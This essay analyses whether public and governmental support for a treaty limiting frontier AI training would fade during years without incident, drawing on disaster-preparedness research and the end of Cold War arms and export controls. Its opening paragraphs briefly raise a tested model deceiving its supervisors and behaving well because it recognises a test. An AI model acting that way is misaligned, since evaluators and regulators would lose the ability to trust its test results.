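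Sealed tests of capability could provide much better evidence than a quiet period. Researchers place a powerful model in an isolated facility and see whether it can do what people fear, such as deceive its supervisors or design a weapon. Suppose the test has a 70 per cent chance of revealing dangerous behaviour if the danger is real, and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm if it isn't. A bad result would raise the inspector's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 47 to 86 per cent. A clean result would lower it to 23 per cent, about as much as another 109 quiet years would.

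Choosing what to test is difficult. A clean result for a permitted model provides little evidence about the far more capable models that the treaty forbids, and someone would have to build one of those to test it. A model might also behave well because it recognised the test. The chance of catching a real danger would then be well below 70 per cent, and a clean result would be much weaker evidence of safety.

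Detected violations are another kind of evidence. If police find a warehouse of hidden chips, they know the limits were constraining someone, but not that the forbidden models are dangerous, since the smuggler may simply want to make money from a harmless product. Investigators would learn more by examining what the smugglers had trained. Finding no violations is also ambiguous, since it could mean that everyone obeys or that the inspectors are ineffective.

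Countries outside the controls offer the most direct comparison. If several countries refused to sign the treaty, built the forbidden systems and came to no harm over many years, the case for it would weaken considerably. But those countries would probably not be able to build such systems. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China, and assumes that the states left outside have much less ability to develop frontier AI. A decade without harm in those states would mostly be evidence about weaker systems. If every capable country signed, as Finke thinks likely, there would be nothing to compare. And if a country outside the treaty did build a system that could cause human extinction, the countries that had signed would be in danger too.

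Finke also considers an absence of AI-related incidents as one of several possible relaxation conditions. The idea has some merit. Under a limit on training, people would probably keep using systems at least as powerful as today's, and serious harm from those systems would be a reason to keep the limit because it would suggest that stronger ones are dangerous too. But a lack of harm would be only a weak reason to loosen the limit, since the permitted systems may simply be too weak to do much damage.

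That difference between permitted and forbidden systems is Finke's most important reason for caution. Safety under the restrictions does not show that development would be safe without them. People could also manipulate the count of incidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause incidents, and companies that wanted it removed could hide them. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing the limit, whatever the condition's purpose.

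Incidents are hard to count even when the people counting them are honest. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write his letters, it may be unclear whether to blame the AI system, its user or its manufacturer. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. At that rate, a treaty that required zero incidents before loosening its limits might never loosen them. The drafters would have to decide how serious an incident must be to count, and a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary fraud might also exclude the small failures that give early warning of a large one.

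He nevertheless rates the condition "medium" for accuracy and "high" for how easily countries could verify it. Both ratings look too high. Countries might well agree, as the inspector, the auditor and the voter all would, that no serious incident had occurred, but still disagree completely about what would happen once the limit was gone.

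## Whether people stop supporting protection that works

After ten quiet years, many voters may decide that the danger from AI was exaggerated. The third premise is that they will then stop supporting the controls. They might not, since most people accept strict rules for aircraft without thinking much about crashes. Voters could also turn against the controls because they are tired of paying for them, even if they fear AI as much as ever. Much of the evidence comes from natural disasters, where a government can spend money to prevent damage or wait and pay for repairs.

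### Relief, prevention and votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether Americans reward presidents for protecting them from floods, hurricanes and similar disasters. They combined election results from more than 3,000 counties with records of damage and federal spending, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness was money spent beforehand, on things like flood defences and emergency planning. Their basic equation, slightly simplified, was:

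V<sub>ct</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>Damage<sub>ct</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>Relief<sub>ct</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>Preparedness<sub>ct</sub> + β<sub>4</sub>V<sub>c,t−1</sub> + γ<sub>c</sub> + η<sub>t</sub> + u<sub>ct</sub>

V is the percentage of county c's vote that went to the president's party in election t. Damage and the two kinds of spending are amounts per person over the previous three years, on a logarithmic scale. γ accounts for lasting differences between counties, η accounts for nationwide influences on the vote that year, and u is the part of the vote that the equation doesn't explain. So β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> show how a county's vote changes when it receives more relief or preparedness money than usual.

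Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

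This neglect was probably expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. The extra spending came to $6.7 million and the saving to $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. After allowing for interest and the gradual decay of flood defences, they valued each dollar spent at about $15. These figures are rough, and the standard error implies that each dollar could plausibly have saved anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle. An additional dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one, because governments tend to start with the most urgent projects.

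The study tests the third premise imperfectly because it didn't measure how much danger people perceived. Voters also rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no detectable credit for collective relief, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can hardly show whether voters are indifferent to prevention or just like receiving payments. Limits on AI training would not pay anyone directly, so politicians might get little credit for them even when everybody was frightened.

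Evidence from New Orleans, which Healy and Malhotra also discuss, comes closer to the premise. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named levees and hurricane protection as their top concern. The change in wording exaggerates the drop, and engineers had repaired some of the damage by then. Still, something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965. The federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. The project was never repealed, but its deadline slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived in 2005.

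### Prevention that people know about

Voters cannot reward prevention work they have never heard of, and Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think this may explain the earlier result better than indifference does. In 2021 they explained the difference between prevention and relief to 2,932 Americans and asked which the government should put first. Prevention was the choice of 69 per cent, and relief of 20 per cent. Most Trump voters chose prevention, as did most people with little trust in government.

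They then described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending on relief. Because people would not actually have to pay an imaginary governor's taxes, the researchers also looked at real referendums. Voters approved 82 per cent of referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with 75 per cent of comparable referendums on all subjects. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because there were only 11 preparedness votes and some of them followed a recent disaster.

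Politicians may not know that this support exists. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same research showed that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who made a similar mistake about AI could cut an inspectorate's budget against the wishes of most voters.

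Gilens and colleagues repeated part of their survey in 2023, when fewer people were preoccupied with COVID-19. Average support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points, and support for more relief spending by 3.0. This fits the third premise, although the decline was modest and people still strongly preferred to put prevention first. The surveys were also only two years apart, so they are weak evidence about what would happen over fifteen years.

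Even voters who know about a protective measure may doubt that it works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, studied this in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, by asking 810 villagers to choose between pairs of imaginary politicians who had dealt with a recent flood. The descriptions varied at random, so a politician might have worked hard on a preparedness plan that failed, or done little and still had a plan that limited the damage.

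Politicians who worked hard on relief won more support than those who worked hard on preparedness. But when villagers learned that a plan had limited the damage, they rewarded it about as much as effective relief. Those who happened to see more examples of hard work succeeding also seemed to give later politicians more credit for preparing. Hartmann concludes that voters value prevention but expect it to fail.

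This is good news for flood defences, because floods still come and people can see the defences work. AI controls would usually lack this advantage. If a limit on training prevents anyone from building a dangerous system, voters never see a threat being stopped, and those who expect prevention to fail have little reason to change their minds.

Distrust of the people in charge may also weaken support for protection. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment in which trust eroded when voters knew that leaders could personally benefit from the policies they supported. Hartmann tested for a similar effect and found no sign that fear of corruption explained the low rewards for preparedness. Such distrust could still arise over AI if a large company backed controls that also kept out smaller competitors.

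Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People who thought a disaster was likely to strike their county gave about the same amount to preparedness as people who didn't. If support follows perceived danger, they should have given more. People who had already lived through a disaster also gave about the same amount as those who hadn't. Patience was a better predictor, and the most patient people gave preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient.

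This is weaker evidence against the premise than it might seem, because a frightened person may want more preparedness and more relief, and a fixed budget would conceal that. Frightened people were more supportive of a proposed flood dam, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once Bechtel and Mannino controlled for party, trust and environmental views. Evidence of effectiveness had a clearer effect. People who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated about $5 million more to preparedness. That is a small increase given the size of the claimed saving, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the survey.

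### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs offered a different reason for expecting support to fade. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, *Up and Down with Ecology*, he argued that public attention to many problems passes through five stages:

1. Before the public notices: the problem is already serious, and perhaps at its worst, but only experts and a few campaigners care about it.
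2. Alarm and enthusiasm: a dramatic event makes the public notice, and people are confident that the country can solve the problem if it tries.
3. Learning the cost: people realise that a solution would take a lot of money or require sacrifices from large groups, sometimes including themselves.
4. Declining interest: some people become discouraged, others find the subject frightening or boring, and a newer problem begins to attract attention.
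5. Afterwards: the problem receives less attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created in the second stage usually survive.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurt only a minority, when its causes also benefited many people, and when it was not exciting enough to stay in the news. AI under a strict treaty could meet all three conditions. The forbidden work would be hurting hardly anyone, many people would want its products, and reports that inspectors had found nothing would be too dull to stay in the news.

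Downs's account differs from the argument about AI controls in why people lose interest. By the fourth stage, they have learned what a solution costs and become tired of hearing about the problem, which could happen even if the protection was failing. They haven't concluded that the danger was imaginary. Downs also expected institutions to outlast the enthusiasm that created them, so someone who accepts his whole theory should have doubts about the fourth premise, that governments dismantle controls once support has gone.

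Later evidence supports the theory only in part. In a 1985 article, Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood compared Gallup polls with changes in American federal agencies and found that reorganisation broadly tracked the peaks of public concern. Opinion on the environment, the subject Downs wrote about, fit the theory less well. The sociologist Riley Dunlap reviewed two decades of polls and found that concern fell after 1970 but never disappeared. It rose again in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration tried to loosen environmental rules, and reached a new high around 1990. The attempt to loosen the rules seems to have helped revive support for them.

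The pattern in the news also varies between countries. Dominique Brossard and her colleagues compared articles on climate change in the New York Times and Le Monde from 1987 to 1997. They found a recognisable cycle in the American paper but a much weaker one in the French paper. A worldwide AI treaty might therefore lose public attention in one member country years earlier than in another.

### Costs that build up

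Controls can lose support even if no voter's estimate of the danger changes. In a 2015 article, *When Policies Undo Themselves*, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described how a policy's own effects can gradually create opposition to it, a process they called self-undermining feedback. Organised groups may suffer losses that nobody expected when the policy began. Politicians can then draw voters' attention to those losses, which people tend to feel more strongly than gains of the same size. New alternatives may also appear and make the old policy seem unnecessary.

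Suppose a voter thinks that an AI treaty's protection is worth $800 a year to her. The treaty costs her $300 in its first year, through higher taxes and going without products it bans. If that cost grows by 12 per cent a year, it will pass $800 in the tenth year. She will then have reason to oppose the treaty, even though she considers AI as dangerous as she did at the start.

Reminding her of the danger would do little good, because she is not making the mistake behind the preparedness paradox. She might change her mind if the treaty became cheaper, or if new evidence persuaded her that its protection was worth more than $800.

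The burden of AI controls could well grow in this way. The largest set of chips that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the price halved every two and a half years, the same set would cost about $31,000 after a decade, and a rule meant for companies and laboratories would also apply to keen hobbyists. Better algorithms would also let people do more with the forbidden chips, so they would give up more by obeying.

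### Aircraft and medicines

Perhaps the best reason to doubt the third premise is that strict safety rules often survive long periods without a disaster. In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. American airlines then went almost sixteen years without another crash on that scale, until a collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67. Few passengers can have worried much about crashes in those years, yet no serious movement arose to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration. Drug regulation has lasted too, and most people still expect new medicines to be tested even though no medicine has ever poisoned them.

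Habit may partly explain why people still support aviation safety rules, since hardly anyone alive remembers flying without a regulator. But if habit were the main reason, recent rules should be much easier to remove than old ones. After the Buffalo crash, Congress required most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience. Regional airlines complained that the rule made pilots scarce, but Congress kept it when it renewed the aviation law in 2024. The rule was barely a decade old, and it survived because relatives of the victims had spent years defending it. This suggests that controls can last without widespread fear when a small group cares intensely about them.

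Trust is another candidate, but people sometimes want stricter rules because they have lost trust in the regulator. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Investigators found serious failings in how American officials had supervised Boeing, and in 2020 Congress tightened the certification process. Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law giving manufacturers a larger part in certifying their own aircraft. Supervision had weakened during years with few crashes, while the public still expected safe aeroplanes.

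The MAX crashes also show how accidents elsewhere can renew support for controls at home. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States escaped the worst because an American official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. Americans could see from the harm abroad what she had prevented, and in 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that their medicines worked. A disaster in another state can also persuade people. Healy and Malhotra note that in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67 per cent of the vote in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for levees hundreds of miles away.

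People are also more likely to keep supporting protection that places little burden on them. Airline passengers pay for safety inspections through their fares without noticing. Support is more fragile when a protective rule is a nuisance. American airports made passengers take off their shoes from 2006 until July 2025, when officials dropped the rule and said that better screening had made it unnecessary. During the AIDS epidemic, the burden of drug regulation became impossible to ignore. Patients who expected to die before new treatments reached them protested outside the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and the agency later created faster routes to approval. The patients knew that untested drugs could be dangerous but thought waiting was worse, which is close to what Jacobs and Weaver describe.

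Visible accidents seem to be the main reason support for aviation and drug regulation has lasted, because they have repeatedly led to stricter rules where habit and trust had not kept supervision strong. Low cost then makes it easier to keep those rules between accidents. Both fields also provide regular reminders of the danger, since small planes crash somewhere in the world every week and trials regularly expose useless or harmful drugs. A successful worldwide limit on frontier AI might produce far fewer reminders and cost much more, so the survival of the aviation and drug agencies is only modest evidence that an AI inspectorate would last as long.

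### Polls on AI controls

Surveys about AI mostly measure support for controls that do not exist yet. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite several as evidence that people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60 per cent supported a proposed six-month pause in development. In 2025, 64 per cent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. These answers show considerable support for caution, but they can't show that it has grown, because the questions were different.

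The wording of a poll also affects its result. The 64 per cent comes from a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and it includes people who chose the stronger answer that superhuman AI should never be developed. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about the six-month pause in its own words and found 51 per cent in favour, noticeably fewer than YouGov had.

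Pew Research Center has a better series, although it measures concern rather than support for controls. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023, then stayed almost level at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

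So concern rose when a striking new product appeared, and it did not fall back over two years without an AI catastrophe. But during those years, companies kept releasing stronger systems, and people encountered AI at work and in the news almost every day. They might have much less to react to during a long halt in development.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a good test of whether support for controls changes with events if a pollster had asked similar samples the same question about controls shortly before and after it. November's congressional elections are a poor substitute. Even if worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats, a voter may oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill, so the result doesn't establish that the attack increased support for limits on frontier AI.

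These polls also don't ask people to give anything up. The governor in the survey by Gilens and colleagues had to raise taxes and cut other programmes, which made support for prevention more convincing. A comparable AI poll would ask whether to keep a limit on AI training if it delayed a cancer treatment by five years, and would repeat the question every year in the same words. If support fell while fear of AI stayed level, the sacrifice would be the more likely cause. If both fell together, the third premise would look stronger.

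## Controls dismantled after the Cold War

The fourth premise is that governments dismantle controls once public support for them has gone. After the Cold War, Western governments closed the committee that had kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union, the United States abolished its arms control agency, and over the next three decades Washington and Moscow let three major nuclear treaties end. Complacency, in the broad sense of no longer taking a real danger seriously, was not the main reason any of these five controls ended.

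A control can end after years of success for at least four reasons, and each should leave different evidence behind:

- The threat has gone: officials can point to a change, such as the collapse of an enemy, that does not depend on the control.
- Success has made a remaining threat look gone: officials call the old warnings exaggerated, or point out that nothing bad has happened, while the control is still holding the danger down.
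- Business and budgets press for release: companies want sales and legislators want savings, whatever they think of the danger.
- Rivalry has returned: governments accuse each other of cheating or hostility and want a free hand.

Only misleading success matches the argument about AI controls.

### How CoCom closed

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, tried to keep militarily useful technology out of the Soviet Union, its allies and China. The United States and its allies created it in 1949, and it eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes a staff of about 20 in an annex to the American embassy in Paris, with weekly consultations in a basement room. No treaty governed CoCom, and each member put the agreed restrictions into its own law.

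CoCom's strength was the veto each member held. Members kept common lists of nuclear equipment, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers. If a Dutch company wanted to sell one of the most closely controlled items to Moscow, the Dutch government had to ask the other 16 members for an exception, and any of them could refuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*, the United States requested the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes, and its partners were aware of this.

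European governments wanted weaker controls for most of CoCom's history. They accepted a broad embargo because of the Korean War, but by the mid-1950s they were pressing for the release of many goods, partly because they depended more on trade with the East than America did. Exporters had been complaining for forty years, so business pressure alone can't explain why CoCom closed when it did. By around 1990, however, the Soviet bloc was collapsing.

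Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. In June 1990, CoCom's members abolished export licences for 38 categories of goods and agreed to replace the limits on another 116 items with a far shorter list, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. In a 1992 history of CoCom, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno doubted that the organisation would survive much longer, because Western Europe had little interest in an embargo without a direct military threat.

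American negotiators traced CoCom's closure to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, but the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded it. In mid-1993 the United States proposed a replacement with a broader membership, and on 16 November CoCom's members agreed to shut the committee down. In January 1994, before it closed, they gave up their vetoes and moved to "national discretion", which, as Grimmett (2006) explains in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, meant that each government decided for itself what to export.

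CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. The day before, the Clinton administration lifted restrictions on selling most commercial computers and telecommunications equipment to Russia, Eastern Europe and China. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Moves to Simplify Overseas Technology Sales* reported that the news delighted industry officials, who gained access to billions of dollars of business a year.

Business clearly got what it wanted, but Lipson thinks the main reason may have been that American officials had come to believe the embargo was holding back reform in Russia and China. On this view, the embargo was now increasing a danger it had once reduced. For example, a Russian tank factory that wanted to make telephones instead might need Western equipment that CoCom restricted, and without that equipment it had more reason to keep making tanks.

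Officials still considered the world dangerous. Robert Rubin, the White House economic adviser who announced the new export policy, said, "We still live in a world of hazards." The 1991 Gulf War had revealed how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, and alarm at this was the main reason governments wanted a successor to CoCom. The Clinton administration hoped the new body would restrict sales to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

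Some contemporaries thought the danger from the old enemies deserved more attention. Sokolski (1994), in *Proliferation*, a Heritage Foundation report published two weeks before CoCom closed, conceded that no superpower alliance threatened the West any longer and that governments could relax controls on cheap computers. But Sokolski, who had run a Pentagon office that worked against the spread of missiles, warned that Russia was selling advanced submarine and missile technology to China and becoming more aggressive towards its neighbours. He thought China's forces were too limited to be much of a worry in 1994 but might look quite different in ten years. He wanted CoCom's successor to be able to expel a member that threatened another's security.

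The best explanation for CoCom's closure is that the threat it was built to meet had gone, which gave exporters and reformers good arguments for lifting the controls. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had visibly dissolved in 1991, and continued export controls were not keeping it from re-forming. Officials gave too little weight to the chance that rivalry with Russia and China would return, but CoCom's success had little to do with that mistake.

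### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's replacement was more than two years late. During the gap, which some people called "NoCom", members kept using the old lists of military goods at their own discretion. Russia was the main obstacle. It had agreed to sell submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft to Iran, and the United States would not admit Russia to the new arrangement until the sales stopped. European governments refused to start the arrangement without Russia. In June 1995 Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, and in July 1996 33 countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement.

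| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 Western countries and allies | 33 at the start, including Russia |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| The most sensitive exports | Every member had to agree | Each government decides alone |
| Selling what another member has refused to sell | Forbidden | Allowed, but for sensitive goods the seller must notify other members |

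CoCom's veto would have been hard to keep. Several allies resented how often the United States had used it, and it would have let Russia, a member of the new Wassenaar Arrangement, block Western sales. Some of CoCom's methods survived, especially its detailed lists of controlled goods. But in December 1999, when American negotiators proposed banning members from selling what another member had refused to sell, Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked the proposal. A Senate committee later called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the international export control groups.

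Chipmaking technology kept moving to China. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit for Congress, found that Chinese chip factories were seven to ten years behind American ones in 1986 but two years behind or less by 2002. It also found that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment. But CoCom still existed for about half of that period, so its closure can explain only part of why the gap narrowed.

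Governments eventually rebuilt some of the controls they had dismantled. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 37 countries committed to controls similar to America's on exports to Russia and Belarus. That October the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and later worked with partner countries to limit sales of the machines. It also used a rule that covers foreign products made with American technology. The rule gives Washington something like its old veto when a foreign factory depends on that technology.

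The danger did return after roughly a quarter of a century, in the sense that Western governments again wanted to keep advanced technology from Moscow and Beijing. Even with hindsight, keeping the full CoCom embargo through those years would have been hard to justify, since it would have punished a fairly friendly Russia for what a later Russian government might do. A better criticism is that Wassenaar had no good way to tighten its rules if relations worsened, and Russia was still a member when it invaded Ukraine.

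### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The United States created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 to work on arms treaties and argue for them inside the government. It had 250 employees when it closed, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999). Its most powerful opponent was Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. ADST's *ACDA USIA Merger into State* (2016) recounts that he considered it one of several unnecessary "Cold War agencies" and wanted the State Department to absorb them.

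Outside Congress, the Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* argued that the Soviet Union was gone and that Presidents Reagan and Bush had already signed the important treaties. It concluded that the little left to negotiate did not justify a separate agency with a budget of $61.2 million a year.

The agency's defenders replied that it was valuable because it was independent. The State Department has to maintain good relations with other countries, and its officials might give up an arms control measure to gain something else. A separate director could argue for the measure directly to the president before other departments bargained it away.

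The Clinton administration wanted the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban, and Helms made the agency's merger into the State Department a condition. Clinton announced the merger on 18 April 1997, six days before the Senate approved the convention. Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999. The Arms Control Association's *'Not with a bang but a whimper'* called the agency an easy sacrifice, because Clinton's two secretaries of state, Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, had both been keen to take it over.

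Saving money was at most a minor reason for the reorganisation. The official in charge said that it would not reduce the total number of jobs, according to Government Executive's *Less Reform Than Meets the Eye* (1999), although he didn't rule out later cuts. Not every opponent had become relaxed about the danger. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that some sceptics of arms control welcomed the chance to silence an agency whose proposals they thought harmful.

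Fading interest still made the agency easier to trade away. Congress gave it less attention after the Cold War, and the Arms Control Association complained that its closure went "almost unnoticed". If voters had been as worried about nuclear war as they were in the early 1980s, Clinton might have found the bargain harder to make. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to fitting the fourth premise. But the government kept most of the agency's work and got a ban on chemical weapons in return.

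Later events weakened the Heritage Foundation's argument that the main work was complete. It had cited four treaties as evidence: one on medium-range missiles, two on long-range weapons (START I and II), and one on tanks and other conventional forces in Europe. By the end of 2023, none of them limited Russia. START II never took effect, START I expired, and the other two collapsed. An agency of 250 people probably couldn't have saved the treaties, but it would still have had work to do.

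### Three nuclear treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. If neither country could shield itself, neither could expect to strike first and survive retaliation. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended the following June. He argued that Russia was no longer an enemy and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea.

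The first half of Bush's case for ending the control was that the old threat had gone. The second half was fear of a different danger, which fits none of the four explanations. Complacency seems unlikely three months after the attacks of 11 September, though he may still have underrated the old danger. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

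The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, citing the Russian missile. It also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such weapons without limit.

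The evidence here points plainly to rivalry. Washington thought the danger was growing and that the treaty constrained only the United States. The treaty's success may also have contributed, because inspections stopped in 2001, as the two sides had planned, once the missiles were gone. American officials believe Russia began developing the forbidden missile later that decade. Inspectors might well have missed it, though, since they visited only sites that each country had declared.

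New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and blamed hostile American actions. In September 2025 it offered to respect the treaty's main limits for one more year without inspections. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea" but apparently never gave a formal answer (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the two countries' deployed long-range nuclear weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

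Distrust of Russia and competition with China explain the expiry of New START much better than complacency does. Trump had told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," but the Kyiv Independent reports that he also called the treaty badly negotiated and said it was being grossly violated. He wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused because its arsenal was so much smaller.

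### Where complacency mattered

| Control | How it ended | Main reason | Part played by complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Members closed it in 1994 | The Soviet threat had gone, and exporters wanted release | Small: officials underrated future rivalry |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Congress merged it in 1999 | A bargain in the Senate | Moderate: few people cared enough to defend it |
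| ABM Treaty | The United States withdrew in 2002 | The old threat seemed gone, and Bush feared new ones | Small |
| INF Treaty | The United States withdrew in 2019 | Rivalry returned | Very little |
| New START | It expired in 2026 | Rivalry returned | Little, except perhaps among the public |

Someone who accepts the fourth premise could reply that public indifference indirectly contributed to the expiry of New START. In June 1982, around a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. There was no protest on that scale when New START expired. Perhaps Trump and Putin could let the treaty lapse only because so few voters would punish them for it.

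This is plausible, and it would make losing public support dangerous even when a control ends for some other reason, but it is hard to test. Frightened voters might have demanded a new treaty or more missiles, as many Americans did in the early 1980s. A large protest in New York would have had no obvious effect on the Kremlin, which had already suspended its part in the treaty.

How to preserve an AI agreement depends on whether indifference or rivalry threatens it. If the United States and China came to suspect each other of cheating, better inspections would help more than reminding voters of the danger, which could even speed up a new race.

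These five controls also can't show how often controls survive, because all of them ended.

### A programme that began when the rivalry ended

The Soviet collapse in 1991 made the country's tens of thousands of nuclear weapons more dangerous, because its guards and scientists might soon go unpaid. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on helping to secure and destroy the weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by 1996.

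The Nunn-Lugar programme is good evidence against the simple claim that countries stop controlling a danger once it seems to have passed. No stolen warhead had exploded and the enemy had just disappeared, so voters had an excuse to relax, and many would have preferred to spend the money at home. The programme passed because a few well-informed legislators understood that the danger remained after the rivalry ended, and it lasted in Russia for more than twenty years.

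Success played some part in its end. By 2012 most of Russia's Soviet-era weapons of mass destruction were gone or more secure, and Russia could afford to guard the rest. The danger really had fallen, which distinguishes this case from the preparedness paradox. But there were other pressures too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites Russian officials' embarrassment at relying on a foreign power for their own security. American budgets had also tightened.

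In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement on which the work depended. A more limited agreement replaced it in June 2013. The Obama administration presented this as an extension, but some current and former congressional staff members saw it as a phase-out of the programme, according to Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*. After Russia seized Crimea, even the reduced version failed. In December 2014 Russian officials told the Americans in Moscow that they would accept no more help with security at a number of nuclear sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015).

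Wounded pride could also be a problem for AI controls. It may be less of one under Plan A, because the auditors would work in both countries, whereas Russia was receiving foreign aid. But a Chinese leader in the eighth quiet year might still want the American auditors out, however dangerous he thought AI was.

### Why NATO survived

CoCom closed within three years of the Soviet collapse, but NATO, the military alliance to which most CoCom members belonged, still exists. Many scholars had expected NATO to break up too, because they thought alliances exist to meet threats and would end once the threat had gone.

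Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, attributes NATO's survival to its rules and procedures, which she calls assets. Some assets are useful only for an organisation's original task, such as a plan to stop Soviet tanks in Germany. Others suit many tasks, such as a headquarters where officers from different countries have learned to work together. NATO also had ways of managing mistrust among its own members. Wallander argues that alliances with these broader assets can adapt when a threat disappears, while those equipped only for an outside enemy will disappear with it.

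Her theory helps explain what happened to CoCom, although she didn't write about it in these terms. CoCom's purpose was to deny technology to a named group of countries, so it could hardly admit them as members. Its more general assets, the lists and the habit of comparing export decisions, passed to Wassenaar. Lipson points out that CoCom had already begun to shift towards stopping the spread of dangerous weapons, so its end was not inevitable. But it symbolised the Cold War, and many governments preferred a new arrangement.

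If an AI inspectorate's staff could also test commercial models for safety or investigate cyberattacks, governments would have reasons to keep it even in years when nobody feared superintelligence. But this other work could also take up so much of the staff's time that the inspectorate stopped looking for secret training runs, even while it remained popular.

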